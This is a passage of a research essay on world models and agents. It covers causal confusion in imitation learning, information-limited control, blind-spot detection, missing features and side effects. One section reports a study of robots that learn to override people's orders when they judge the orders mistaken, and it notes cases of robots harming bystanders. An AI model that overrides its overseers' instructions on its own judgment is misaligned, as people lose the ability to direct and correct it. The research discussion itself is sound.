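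Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The method still worked on average, which suggests that it can work even when agents are somewhat incompetent. However, the agents planned using explicit models, so the experiment tests whether an observer can recover an existing model. It gives no evidence about agents without an explicit one.

Cifuentes shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. Each goal needs to offer only two sequences, whereas the original proof uses goals that combine a very large number of them. He also allows agents to act at random, as long as δ is less than one half. The limit is needed because an agent that chooses between the two sequences by coin toss always achieves at least half the best possible success rate, yet its choices contain no information about the world.

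Cifuentes's result for partial observation is weaker than it may seem. Because the goals have no deadline, an optimal agent can move at random after the first action until it happens to complete the sequence. It needs the transition probabilities only to choose a goal at the start, and it may achieve that goal without detecting it. Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if slow success counted for less.

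Agents that look only one step ahead need to know far less about the world. Suppose that in some state, the probability of each next state is the same whichever action the agent takes. Every action is then equally good for any immediate goal, whatever those probabilities are, so the agent's choice is no evidence of what they are. More generally, the agent only needs to know which action is best for each immediate goal, and it can know this even if it has all the probabilities wrong.

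### New environments and memory

So far the agent has faced new goals in a familiar environment. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had already studied what happens when the environment changes instead. They proved that an agent with low regret across a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximate causal model, a model of which variables influence which others.

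Richens and colleagues combine the two results and conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. Suppose that wet floors and warning signs nearly always appear together in a hospital. A robot that knows how often each combination occurs can plan for any goal there, without knowing whether wet floors cause people to put out signs or signs cause wet floors. But if the hospital runs out of signs, only a robot that knows which causes which can work out that the floors will still be wet.

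In both results, the agent is told which goal or environment it faces. Yamin and colleagues study agents that have to infer their environment from experience. Suppose a robot works in two buildings with identical junctions, but the laboratory is on the left in one building and on the right in the other. At the junction, the robot can't tell from its current observation which way to turn. If it does well in both buildings, it must have already stored information that distinguishes them.

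Their theorem gives a minimum for this difference in memory. It assumes that any nearly optimal agent reaches the junction with at least some fixed probability, and that the good actions there do not overlap. Suppose that the robot always reaches the junction, later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, and a wrong turn costs 10 points. If the robot's average score in each building is within 1 point of the best possible, the total variation distance between its memory states in the two buildings must be at least

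1 − 1/10 − 1/10 = 0.8

A distance of 0 would mean the memory states were distributed identically, and 1 would mean their distributions did not overlap. If the same turn were good enough in both buildings, the robot would not need to remember anything about them.

Remembering which building it is in does not give the robot a full model of either building. Yamin and colleagues prove that an observer can approximately reconstruct the probabilities of the next state from the agent's memory. Their proof requires the memory to contain enough information to predict each action's value for an additional set of goals that test what happens next. If these goals test only broad differences, such as whether the way is clear, the reconstruction is equally broad.

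### What a poor model rules out

Together, these theorems suggest that a deliberately limited world model makes an agent less general. If low regret on every goal in a wide range requires an accurate model, an agent with an inaccurate model must have high regret on at least one of those goals. The agent may still perform well on most of them, and on the task its users care about.

Suppose that the door opens on 90% of presses, but a robot acts as if the figure were 80%. It has to choose between two goals for the next 100 presses, having the door open at most 85 times or having it open more than 85 times. The robot chooses the first goal because it estimates a 92% chance of success. The actual chance is 7%, compared with 93% for the second goal.

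If the robot's only job is to press the button until the door opens, the same error is harmless, because pressing again is right for either probability. A robot that could take a detour may not need an accurate estimate either. If each press takes 10 seconds and opens the door with probability p, the average time to get through is 10/p seconds, or about 11 seconds for p = 0.9 and 12.5 for p = 0.8. If the detour takes a minute, the door is faster on average in both cases, and the robot would choose wrongly only if its estimate were below one in six.

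Whether an agent counts as general also depends on the states in which its goals are expressed. If states that differ only in floor colour can be merged without loss, the eight resulting groups form a smaller world with its own transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues' theorem then applies to that world if it meets their other conditions. A robot could achieve every goal about doors, people and water without knowing anything about floor colour. The three groups based on the best action do not form such a world, because states within the "stop" group lead to different futures. A robot that distinguishes only these three groups can do its job, but its model will not support a wide range of other goals.

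A designer can therefore leave out much of the world if the task is fixed and the omitted differences never change which actions are acceptable. The second condition is hard to check in advance, and an agent that wrongly treats two situations as the same can fail to notice when it should act differently.

### Small models and interpretable models

A smaller model might also be easier for people to understand, which would help them predict the agent that uses it. Merging by bisimulation may help, because each group is a list of real states that someone can inspect. For example, "door open, way clear, floor dry, any colour" is simpler than three separate descriptions and just as meaningful.

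However, bisimulation does not always give the smallest possible model. Suppose a button's mechanism can be in good, middling or worn condition, and pressing the button opens the door with probability 0.9, 0.7 or 0.5 respectively. After each press, the mechanism's condition is redrawn at random from the same distribution, so it affects only the next press. Bisimulation keeps all three conditions because their probabilities differ. But a middling mechanism behaves exactly like one that is equally likely to be good or worn, since (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. The model can therefore drop the middling condition and use an equal mix of the other two in its place.

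A designer could also remove the good condition, by writing its probability in terms of the other two:

0.9 = 2 × 0.7 − 1 × 0.5

The weights, 2 and −1, add up to 1 as probabilities do, but a probability cannot be negative. In this example, the designer can avoid negative weights by removing the middling condition. Rosas and colleagues report that for some systems, no model with ordinary probabilities is as small as this kind of redundancy would suggest. If they allow negative weights, they can always remove the redundant states and reach the minimum size.

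The resulting model gives the correct probability for every sequence of outcomes, but its internal states no longer describe conditions the world could be in. Nobody can run it to generate a possible history of those states. In this case, the smallest model is harder to interpret than a larger one.

Rosas and colleagues also describe a model for understanding what an agent could learn. It treats two histories of actions and outcomes as the same if they give identical predictions for every future sequence of actions. They prove that this is the smallest model whose state contains only information from the past, and that every other model of this type reduces to it through bisimulation. Models whose state is not limited to past information can be smaller.

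To investigate an accident, such as a robot slipping, an operator may want to run the model backwards from the slip to find the events that probably led to it. Only some models can run in both directions while reproducing the same outcomes, so a designer who wants this option may have to use a larger model.

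## Why using less information can make an agent steadier

Even if a task requires only a small part of what an agent's sensors deliver, a designer could pass everything on and let the agent ignore the rest. A perfect learner would lose nothing by this. The argument for withholding the surplus is about imperfect learners, and it has four steps:

1. Most of the detail an agent could observe makes no difference to its task.
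2. An agent that learns from observations containing such detail may come to depend on it.
3. When the detail changes, an agent that depends on it acts differently, and usually worse.
4. An agent that never receives the detail will therefore behave more steadily.

An agent is steady if its behaviour changes little when something irrelevant to its task changes. Part of the argument follows from logic alone, as with the colour-blind robot, which cannot respond to the repainted corridor's new colour. We need experiments to find out how often agents learn to depend on irrelevant detail, whether withholding that detail is the best remedy, and what else the agent loses when it is withheld.

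### How little of an image is enough

*Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) gives the example of a lane-keeping system in a car. The camera may deliver millions of bits, but the system needs only the few that describe the car's position relative to the lane. A car that has to do more than keep its lane may need different bits at different times. If a child runs into the road, a part of the image that was irrelevant a second ago becomes the most important one.

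Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, built agents that select a few parts of each image. The agents shrink each video frame to 96 × 96 pixels and divide it into 529 overlapping patches of 7 × 7 pixels. A small attention module compares every patch with every other and ranks them by importance. The controller, which chooses the action, receives only features of the ten highest-ranked patches, such as their locations. These patches cover at most 490 of the 9,216 pixels, or about 5% of the image.

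The two parts together have fewer than 4,000 parameters. In a car-racing game, the agent averaged 914 points over 100 consecutive trials, where 900 counts as solving the task. In a game that involves dodging monsters' fireballs, it averaged 1,125 points, where 750 counts as solving the task.

The agents also coped with changes they had not seen in training. The racing agent did about as well when the scenery was brighter or darker, or when the image had bars at its sides or a blob in the background. The fireball agent survived in rooms with higher walls, different floor textures or a distracting sign. Conventional agents failed when irrelevant elements changed. The web version of *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* attributes its agents' success to their ability to "not see things" that might confuse them.

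This limit is weaker than disconnecting a sensor, because the attention module still reads the whole image to rank the patches, so a change anywhere can affect the ranking. The module selects only ten patches, so if a bright object in the background ranks highly, it can displace a road edge, and the controller may steer by the wrong thing. The module can also leave out something important if it doesn't resemble anything that mattered in training. If the controller receives only the locations of the patches, it cannot tell a fireball from a harmless object in the same position.

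### When more information makes an imitator worse

Evidence that agents learn to depend on irrelevant detail comes from *behavioural cloning*, which trains a network to predict an expert's actions from what the expert observed. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One receives the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked.

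Both networks predict the driver's actions well. In the recordings, the light is on most of the time the driver is braking, so the first network can learn to brake when the light is on. On the road, however, the light comes on only after the network itself has braked. It may therefore fail to brake for a pedestrian. The second network cannot use the light, so it has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian.

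The light works as it did before, but its relation to the rest of the scene has changed because the network now controls the brake instead of the human. An agent that learns by imitation can thus cause its own distribution shift, even if nobody changes anything in its surroundings.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the observations in five standard tasks: driving a car up a hill, making a simulated one-legged robot hop, and playing three Atari games. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. They also trained networks of the same design on the same demonstrations without the previous action. In the hill and hopping tasks, these networks received random noise in its place, so that both sets of networks had the same number of inputs.

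Networks that were not given the previous action approached the expert's performance as they received more demonstrations, while networks that were given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In the game Pong, the network given the previous action was better at predicting the expert's actions in demonstrations it had not seen, but worse at playing.

de Haan and colleagues also report an earlier experiment by Dequan Wang and others, in which networks learned to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One version received the car's recent path and the other did not:

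| Measure | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network with less information did better on every measure of actual driving, although the collision figures varied widely (with reported spreads of 5.72 and 2.55). A designer who compared the two networks only on recorded demonstrations would choose the one that drives worse.

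Studying the recordings more carefully is not enough to identify the misleading input. In the hill task, the two variables that determine the expert's action share 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with it, while the irrelevant previous action shares 0.654 bits. The previous action therefore looks more useful than one of the real causes. Taking the previous state and action into account does not help, because all three figures then fall below 0.03 bits. To separate causes from correlates, a designer has to change the inputs or let the agent act.

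The driving example also complicates the argument, because a car's recent path contains useful information about its motion. Some tasks are impossible without memory, as with the robot that has to know which of two buildings it is in. The network without the path drove better because it avoided a misleading shortcut, but it may have lost information it could have used.

### A robot that depends on clutter

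Chen, Zhang and colleagues found a similar dependence in a more modern system (*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, 2025). They trained a simulated two-armed robot to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. During training, six other cubes lay on the table, always with the same positions and colours. The robot completed 89% of transfers with these cubes present, but only 23% after the researchers removed them. Without them, it still touched the red cube in 87% of trials, so most of its failures came later in the task.

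Their remedy adapts one that de Haan and colleagues proposed. During training, a random mask hides about half of the features the network extracts from each image, so the network learns to act on many different subsets. The researchers then run the robot with various masks and use the rewards to estimate which features help. With 153,600 features, there are too many possible masks to try them all, so the method gives each feature a score and combines these scores to rate a mask.

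Chen and colleagues compared this with a more common remedy called domain randomisation, which varies the training environment. These are the success rates once the table was clear:

| Training method | Completed transfers |
|---|---|
| Standard | 23% |
| Six extra cubes, varied positions and colours | 34% |
| One to six extra cubes, all numbers equally likely | 91% |
| Masks in training, random mask in use | 48% |
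| Masks in training, mask chosen by trial | 82% |

Hiding features clearly made the robot steadier. But even a random mask doubled the success rate, so part of the benefit seems to come from training with incomplete information, whichever features are missing. The best result came from a robot that received all the information and more varied examples. Varied training worked much less well when the training tables were all crowded, and it requires more demonstrations. All of these results come from one simulated task.

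Practice can also prevent the problem. In *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), the agent tries out its policy, and a second network rewards it for behaviour that resembles the expert's. de Haan and colleagues found that adding the previous action did not significantly affect GAIL in the hopping task, but GAIL needed about 1,500 practice runs to match their own method, which needed only tens.

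*Imitating, Fast and Slow* (Qi, Abbeel and Grover, 2022) reports that the same extra input does harm GAIL. The two results are compatible because the experiments differ. Qi and colleagues trained the agent with its previous action among the observations, then replaced that action with random noise. Practice had corrected for the agent's own effect on the input, but not for someone else changing it later. On a simulated walking task, GAIL's average return (total reward) was 3,847 in the ordinary test and 2,052 with the noise.

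Qi and colleagues then added planning. Before each step, the agent simulates the results of several possible actions and chooses the one with the highest predicted return. With the same misleading input, this agent's return on the walking task fell from 4,403 in the ordinary test to 3,891. On the hopping task, it fell further, from 3,633 to 1,717, and varied widely between runs. Planning takes more computation and slows the agent's reactions, but it made the agent steadier without withholding any information from it.

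So the first three steps of the argument hold up well, at least for imitators. Withholding detail helps when the detail is misleading, but so do varied training, practice and planning. A designer also often has to run the agent to find out which details to withhold.

### Charging an agent for information

Instead of choosing which inputs to remove, a designer can limit how much information an agent takes from them and let training decide what to keep. Robust Predictable Control, the method that gives Eysenbach and colleagues' paper its title, does this with three neural networks:

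- An *encoder*, φ(zₜ | sₜ), turns the current observation into an internal representation zₜ. (The method assumes that the agent can observe the full state, sₜ.)
- A *predictive model*, m(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ), predicts the next representation from the current one and the action.
- A *policy*, π(aₜ | zₜ), chooses an action from the representation alone.

All three learn together to maximise a reward that includes a charge for information:

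reward − λ [log φ(zₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) − log m(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)]

The expression in brackets measures the information used in one step, and λ sets the penalty per bit. The first logarithm is high when the encoder fixes the representation precisely, which takes information from the observation. Subtracting the second removes the part the model had already predicted. If the model predicts the next representation as precisely as the encoder produces it, the two cancel and the observation adds no penalty. Training adjusts λ automatically to keep the agent's average information use within a set limit.

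Earlier methods penalized even information the agent could have predicted, because they compared each representation with a fixed distribution instead of a prediction. An agent that had just observed a closed door would be penalized again at the next step for observing that it was still closed.

We can calculate this quantity for the delivery robot. Suppose its model assigns every floor a 2% chance of being wet, and its encoder always detects water correctly. Registering a dry floor then takes −log₂ 0.98, or about 0.03 bits, and registering a wet one takes −log₂ 0.02, or about 5.6 bits. The average is 0.14 bits per trip, which equals the entropy of the floor's condition.

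Whether detecting wet floors is worth the information penalty depends on how bad a slip is. If the robot loses one point per bit and nothing for slowing down, detecting every wet floor is better than ignoring water when the penalty for a slip is more than 0.14/0.02, or about 7 points. If only one floor in a thousand were wet, the penalty for a slip would have to be more than about 11 points. Penalizing information thus makes an agent somewhat more likely to ignore rare hazards, but it can still detect them if the harm is large enough. A robot with no moisture sensor ignores water however large the penalty for a slip. Neither robot can learn the value of detecting a hazard that never occurred in training.

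The robot can also use less information by changing what it does. For example, it could always drive slowly, or take a route where the floor is always dry. Because the reward includes a penalty for using information, training favours actions that lead to predictable situations, as well as actions that work without close observation.

### What the compressed agents did

In one test, a simulated two-legged robot called Walker had to walk using only 0.3 bits per observation. It achieved a return of 3,562 with Robust Predictable Control, compared with 1,978 for an earlier kind of information limit combined with a memory network and about 530 for two versions without memory. The agents all had the same information budget, so the result shows that prediction makes better use of scarce information, but not whether an agent does better with less of it.

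Compression also changed how the agents moved. The Walker needed the most information when a foot touched the ground, so the compressed version took longer steps. In a simulated driving task that rewarded speed, agents with smaller information budgets overtook fewer cars, because overtaking requires knowing precisely where the other cars are. In a second task, which kept the agent in its lane, the researchers designed the reward to encourage aggressive driving. The compressed agent still stayed more than 30 metres behind the car in front, while agents that came within 15 metres used more information.

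A long following distance does leave more room for error. But the amount of information the agent uses measures how hard a situation is to predict, which only sometimes matches how dangerous it is. If the car in front had always driven at a constant speed in training, following it closely would have required little information too. Compression alone also did not prevent collisions in the overtaking task. The agent often crashed at first, so Eysenbach and colleagues added a penalty of 50 points for crashing.

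The researchers then tested whether agents that used less information coped better with disturbances:

- **Missing observations.** They withheld observations at random from two simulated robots, including the Walker. The compressed agents replaced each missing observation with the model's prediction. They did no better than the other agents when nothing was missing, but lost less reward when much was missing.
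- **Altered observations.** They searched for small changes to the observations of a four-legged robot, Ant, that would do the most damage. Agents that used fewer bits achieved higher returns.
- **Altered physics.** Small adversarial changes to Ant's state flipped over agents that used three or more bits, while agents that used fewer stayed upright. Compressed agents also coped better when Ant's body became heavier or the ground more slippery.

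When the tests changed weight or friction, the advantage appeared only if the changes were large. Eysenbach and colleagues used much larger changes than previous studies because ordinary agents already coped with small ones. They acknowledge that agents limited to little information will often receive less reward on the task they trained for, and think this loss is probably unavoidable.

### Does less information mean more predictable actions?

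Eysenbach and colleagues treat behaviour as simple if it is predictable. Information theory makes it possible to say how far a limit on information makes actions predictable. Suppose an observer knows the three networks, the previous representation and the previous action, which together form K. The observer's uncertainty about the next action has two parts:

H(Aₜ | K) = I(Aₜ ; sₜ | K) + H(Aₜ | sₜ, K)

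The first part is the *mutual information* between the action and the current observation, which is how much knowing the observation would help the observer predict the action. On average, it cannot exceed the amount of information the agent uses per observation. If an agent uses 0.3 bits per observation, the current observation adds at most 0.3 bits to the uncertainty about the agent's next action.

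The second part is randomness within the agent, which the information penalty does not limit. A robot that chose its speed by tossing a coin would take no information from its surroundings, but nobody could predict its speed. The encoder and policy in Robust Predictable Control both sample randomly during training. A porter in a hospital corridor also does not know the robot's previous representation, so may find its actions much harder to predict than this bound suggests.

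A second guarantee concerns outcomes over a whole episode. Suppose the agent stops observing and acts only on its model's predictions, which engineers call *open-loop* control. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that its expected return falls by at most

R_max × √(C/2)

where R_max is the highest possible return and C limits the total information cost of an episode, with later steps counting for less. If C = 0.02, the agent loses at most 10% of R_max. If C = 2, the bound is the whole of R_max, so it guarantees nothing.

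Since C is a total, even a small cost at each step soon adds up. With a discount factor of 0.99, which the researchers use as an example, an episode counts as about 100 full steps. This gives the following limits:

| Average cost per observation | C | Largest loss, as a share of R_max |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.02 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 224% |
| 0.3 | 30 | 387% |
| 3 | 300 | 1,225% |

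The budgets in the experiments ranged from 0.1 to 10 bits per observation. All of them exceed the limit of 0.02, even though the bound uses natural logarithms, which make each bit count as 0.69. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for any of these budgets. With a budget of 0.1 per observation, it would be informative only for episodes shorter than 20 effective steps. So the evidence that these agents can manage without some of their observations comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

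### What the tests leave unchanged

The main objection to this evidence is that none of the tests adds something new that calls for a different kind of action, such as a barrier across the racetrack. Some tests change details that are irrelevant to the task by design, such as the brightness of the scenery, cubes on a table or a number in the corner of a screen. Others change weight and friction, which do matter, but these were part of the agents' world throughout training, and the right response is still to keep walking.

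The slippery ground comes closest to such a test, and the compressed agents did well on it. It is still easier than the wet floor in the hospital, because Ant can observe its own body's movements and so gets some evidence that its feet are slipping. A delivery robot without a moisture sensor may have no evidence of water until it brakes. The researchers also measured Ant's return rather than the harm a fall might cause.

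Eysenbach and colleagues prove that an agent with a small information budget is less likely to do much better or worse in a new environment than it does on average. But they assume that the new environment comes from the same distribution as the training environments, so their result does not cover new kinds of hazards.

An agent can pass these tests because it does not respond to what has changed, but the same insensitivity may make it fail when the change matters. The fireball agent survived in a room with a distracting sign. If the sign had marked a trap, an agent that ignored it would have walked into the trap.

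## Blind spots: situations the agent cannot tell apart

An agent that ignores signs treats a room the same way whether or not it has a sign. Researchers use the term *perceptual aliasing* when several states of the world look identical to an agent. Much of it is harmless, as when a delivery robot cannot tell red floors from blue ones.

Aliasing becomes dangerous when states that look alike require different actions. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car that learns to drive in a simulator with no ambulances or fire engines. On a real road it cannot represent an ambulance, so it keeps driving when it should pull over. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives a version of the same example in which the ambulance looks to the agent like a big white car. More practice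 in the simulator cannot help, because nothing there would teach the agent the difference.

Both papers define a blind spot formally. Let π(o) be the action the agent takes after observation o, and let A(s, a) be 0 if action a is acceptable in state s and 1 if it is not. The observation o is a blind spot if

A(s, π(o)) = 1 for at least one real state s that produces o

Whether an observation is a blind spot therefore depends on the policy as well as the sensors. If a robot without a moisture sensor drives fast along every clear corridor, each one that is sometimes wet is a blind spot, but none would be if the robot always drove slowly.

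Whether an agent has a blind spot also depends on who decides which actions are acceptable. A strict supervisor might accept only the best action in each state, which means moving fast on dry floors and slowly on wet ones. The robot without a moisture sensor then has a blind spot whichever speed it chooses. The definition also doesn't account for how likely a state is, so one that occurs once in a million trips counts as much as one that occurs every day.

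### What it costs not to see water

Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 point for driving fast on a dry floor and 0.6 for driving slowly on any floor. It loses 50 points for driving fast on a wet floor, and 2% of floors are wet. A robot that sees water drives fast on dry floors and slowly on wet ones, so it averages

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.992

A robot that cannot see water has to choose one speed for both. If it always drives fast, it averages

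0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 50 = −0.02

| Robot | What it does | Points it expects | Points it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees water | Slows down on wet floors | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Cannot see water, knows that 2% of floors are wet | Always drives slowly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cannot see water, trained only on dry floors | Always drives fast | 1 | −0.02 |

An observer who knows both blind robots' policies can predict their speed perfectly. The robot that accounts for the odds loses about 0.39 points per trip because of its blindness, but it never slips. The one that has never encountered water predicts the highest score of the three for itself but gets the lowest, and it slips on one trip in 50.

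More training on dry floors would not help either robot. It would only confirm the fast robot's estimate of 1 point. The slow robot can already predict what happens on dry floors, but it cannot tell when it is on one. Extra dry trips could make the slow robot dangerous, because driving fast scores higher on average whenever fewer than 0.4/51 of floors, or about 0.8%, are wet. If the robot learned from 1,000 trips that 2% of floors are wet, and then counted 1,600 dry training trips as further evidence about the hospital, its estimate would fall below this threshold and it would start to drive fast.

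Knowing the true odds does not guarantee safety either. If 0.5% of floors were wet, driving fast would average about 0.75 points. A blind robot given these odds and designed to maximize its average score would drive fast and slip on one trip in 200.

### A narrow view in a trained agent

Ovalle and Lucas (2021), in *Predictive Control Using Learned State Space Models via Rolling Horizon Evolution*, compared two agents that each learned a world model from images and used it to plan. The task was to move a simulated rat across a 7 × 7 grid to reach some cheese and avoid a hole. One agent received an image of the whole grid, and the other received an image of only the 3 × 3 area around the rat.

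With nothing else moving on the grid, the agent with the narrow view and the agent that saw the whole grid did about equally well, and the one with the narrow view needed fewer steps early in training. The researchers then added a spider that moved at random and ended the attempt if it met the rat. The agent with the narrow view again learned faster at first, but the agent that saw the whole grid later reached the cheese more reliably.

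Early on, the agent with the full view stayed near its starting corner, apparently just to avoid the spider. Ovalle and Lucas suggest that the agent with the limited view was bolder because most of its observations did not contain the spider, so it had less need to model the spider. This would also explain why it was less reliable later. It saw at most 9 of the 49 squares, so a spider just outside its view looked the same as one on the far side of the grid. But the evidence is thin because it comes from one small grid and three training runs per condition.

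### Why good experience does not prove safety

A human supervisor judges an agent's actions in the real state of the world, but the agent can only link each judgement to the observation it received. A single judgement of "unacceptable" proves that the observation is a blind spot, but even a thousand judgements of "acceptable" do not prove that it is safe, because they may all have come from a harmless state that looks the same to the agent as a dangerous one.

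If 2% of floors are wet, there is a 36% chance that 50 trips will include no wet floor. It takes 149 trips to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one. If one floor in 10,000 is wet, it takes about 30,000 trips. These figures assume that the test trips are a random sample. Tests run only in summer provide no evidence about snow brought in on visitors' boots.

The asymmetry means an agent cannot simply go by the majority of the judgements. Robohub's *identifying artificial intelligence blind spots* gives the example of a system that acts correctly nine times out of ten near an ambulance, so a majority vote would label the situation safe.

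### Learning a map of blind spots

Ramakrishnan and colleagues try to predict where the blind spots are, starting with one of two kinds of feedback. With *corrections*, a supervisor watches the agent and stops it when it is about to do something unacceptable. With *demonstrations*, the supervisor carries out the task, and the agent notes each time it would have acted differently. Demonstrations are probably easier to obtain, but they produce false alarms, because the agent's action may differ from the supervisor's and still be acceptable.

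An algorithm then combines the judgements for each observation. It estimates how common blind spots are and how often each kind of judgement is misleading, uses these estimates to relabel the observations, and repeats both steps until the labels stop changing. For corrections, the researchers set the false-alarm rate to zero.

Finally, they train a classifier on these labels to estimate how likely any observation is to be a blind spot, including observations without feedback. Because blind spots may be so rare that a classifier could do well by labeling every observation safe, the researchers repeat the blind-spot examples during training. They then set the alarm threshold so that alarms are about as common as blind spots in the data. When the classifier raises an alarm, the agent asks the supervisor what to do.

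They tested the method on two games, with a program in place of a human supervisor. In Catcher, the agent learns to move a paddle under falling fruit. In the test version, some fruit on the right-hand side is bad and the agent should move away from it, but the agent cannot see which. In FlappyBird, the agent learns to fly a bird high and then swoop through gaps between pipes. In the test version, the agent loses 100 points for flying high near certain copper pipes, but it cannot see what the pipes are made of.

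The researchers scored the maps with the F1 measure, which is 1 if a map marks every blind spot and nothing else. In Catcher, feedback on randomly chosen states gave scores above 0.99 when the supervisor accepted only the best action. But real supervisors don't judge random states, and scores fell to 0.45–0.49 with corrections or demonstrations. When the supervisor objected only to serious errors, corrections gave a score of 0.52 on new observations and demonstrations 0.27 at best. An expert keeps well away from bad fruit, so demonstrations contain little information about the dangerous positions the agent will get into.

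Even an inaccurate map can be useful if it raises the alarm in the right places. These are the results for FlappyBird with the more lenient supervisor:

| Agent | Reward | How often it asks for help |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | −316 | 0% |
| Map from demonstrations | −186 | 23% |
| Map from demonstrations, with false alarms removed | −373 | 5% |
| Map from corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Always asks | 13 | 100% |

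The map from corrections closed 58% of the gap between never asking and always asking, although the agent still lost many points. Removing the false alarms from the demonstrations made the agent do worse than if it had never asked. At the start of a demonstration, the expert flies low where the agent would have flown high. Flying high is still acceptable at that point, so the map without the false alarms marks it as safe. The agent then flies on without asking and ends up too high near a copper pipe.

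In their 2020 paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the original method did not work well in some settings. They find that imperfect demonstrations produce better maps than perfect ones, because a supervisor who makes mistakes visits a wider range of states. They also propose adding a few corrections to the demonstrations.

### What the agent must still be able to see

The method assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. An agent that cannot recognise an ambulance may still see that a vehicle is large or white. Catcher satisfies this assumption by design, because bad fruit falls only on the right and the agent can see where each fruit is.

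Suppose that all the hospital's wet floors are in the entrance hall, which the delivery robot crosses on one trip in ten. A robot without a moisture sensor could learn to drive slowly on those trips and fast on all the others. It would average

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96

This is almost as much as the robot that sees water earns. But if floors are equally likely to be wet anywhere, at any time, the map cannot help the robot predict where water is. The robot must treat either every corridor as possibly wet or none, and its safe choice earns 0.6 again.

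The robot's own uncertainty cannot replace a map, because an agent can be confident and wrong in a blind spot. Methods that look for unfamiliar situations also fail there because, according to the 2020 paper, they need features that distinguish the new situation from the old ones.

In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and Nushi (2019) use human demonstrations to identify features that people rely on and the agent lacks. They then train a map of blind spots and hand control back and forth between agent and human. For example, if people slow down in some corridors and nothing the robot observes explains why, its model is probably missing a feature.

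### Missing and surplus features

A model can also leave out something that matters to the person giving the orders. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The person sometimes gives a poor order. The robot treats the orders as evidence of what the person wants, and takes the action that best serves its current estimate. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the action:

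r(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + … + θ_d φ_d(s, a)

Each φ is a feature, such as speed or noise, and each θ is the weight the person gives it. The robot knows the features but has to learn the weights. If it has the right features and a reliable way of estimating the weights, it eventually does better than a robot that always obeys, because it learns to override the person's mistakes.

Milli and colleagues then simulated robots whose models had the wrong features. Robots with extra features still did better than a robot that always obeyed, and they followed more orders than a robot with the correct model. Robots with missing features followed fewer orders than they should have, and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed.

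A proof shows that, given enough orders, a reliable estimate gives each surplus feature a weight of zero, so the robot still reaches the greatest possible advantage over obedience. The findings that missing features cause harm and that surplus features make the robot more obedient come only from simulations.

Milli and colleagues prove that the robot can follow an order only if some set of weights would make that action the best one, which helps to explain the disobedience. Suppose a robot can drive at low, medium or high speed and believes that people care only about speed. High speed is best if the weight on speed is positive, and low speed is best if it is negative, so the robot will never follow an order to drive at medium speed unless it concludes that speed doesn't matter and the three options tie. A person may want medium speed because the floor is damp, but the robot can only interpret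 the order as a mistake. If its model also had a feature for grip, some combination of weights would make medium speed the best choice.

Milli and colleagues conclude that surplus features are far better than missing ones, while de Haan and colleagues found that an extra input made imitation-trained agents worse. The two results are compatible because Milli and colleagues simulated statistically independent features, so the surplus ones could not stand in for the useful ones, whereas the extra input in the imitation experiments was closely related to the correct action. Milli and colleagues' features also describe what a person values rather than what a sensor measures, so their result supports giving a robot a rich model of people's preferences and only indirectly supports giving it more sensors.

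The paper also proposes a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether the weights it would infer from each order alone would lead it to choose the ordered action. If its features are right, they nearly always should. If they often don't, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In the simulations, robots that used this test did better when features were missing, and no worse when none were.

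### Side effects outside the task

Sometimes the omitted feature has nothing to do with the task as its designer stated it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) reviews cases in which an agent does its job but also causes an unwanted effect. In one example, a driverless car drives fast through puddles and splashes pedestrians, which is the best policy if the car is rewarded only for short journeys.

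Such a car could even pass the bisimulation test for which details can be left out, since the test detects only omissions that affect the reward the designer wrote down. Splashing someone changes neither that reward nor the rest of the journey, so under this test the designer could merge puddles beside pedestrians with all other puddles.

Simple tasks have side effects too. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and spread them around the house. Another, in South Korea, caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, a problem that emerged only once the product was in use in Asia. An incomplete model can also make an agent too cautious. In Boston, driverless cars stopped for seagulls that would not leave the road. The software did not include the fact that a car can startle birds by edging forward, so the developers later added it.

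Several remedies in the review penalise an agent for disturbing its surroundings more than necessary, for example by comparing their current state with what it would be if the agent had done nothing. These remedies work only if the agent's model represents whatever the agent disturbs. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that many models include only the features relevant to the task, so a vacuum cleaner whose model has no variable for smeared floors cannot count smearing as a disturbance.

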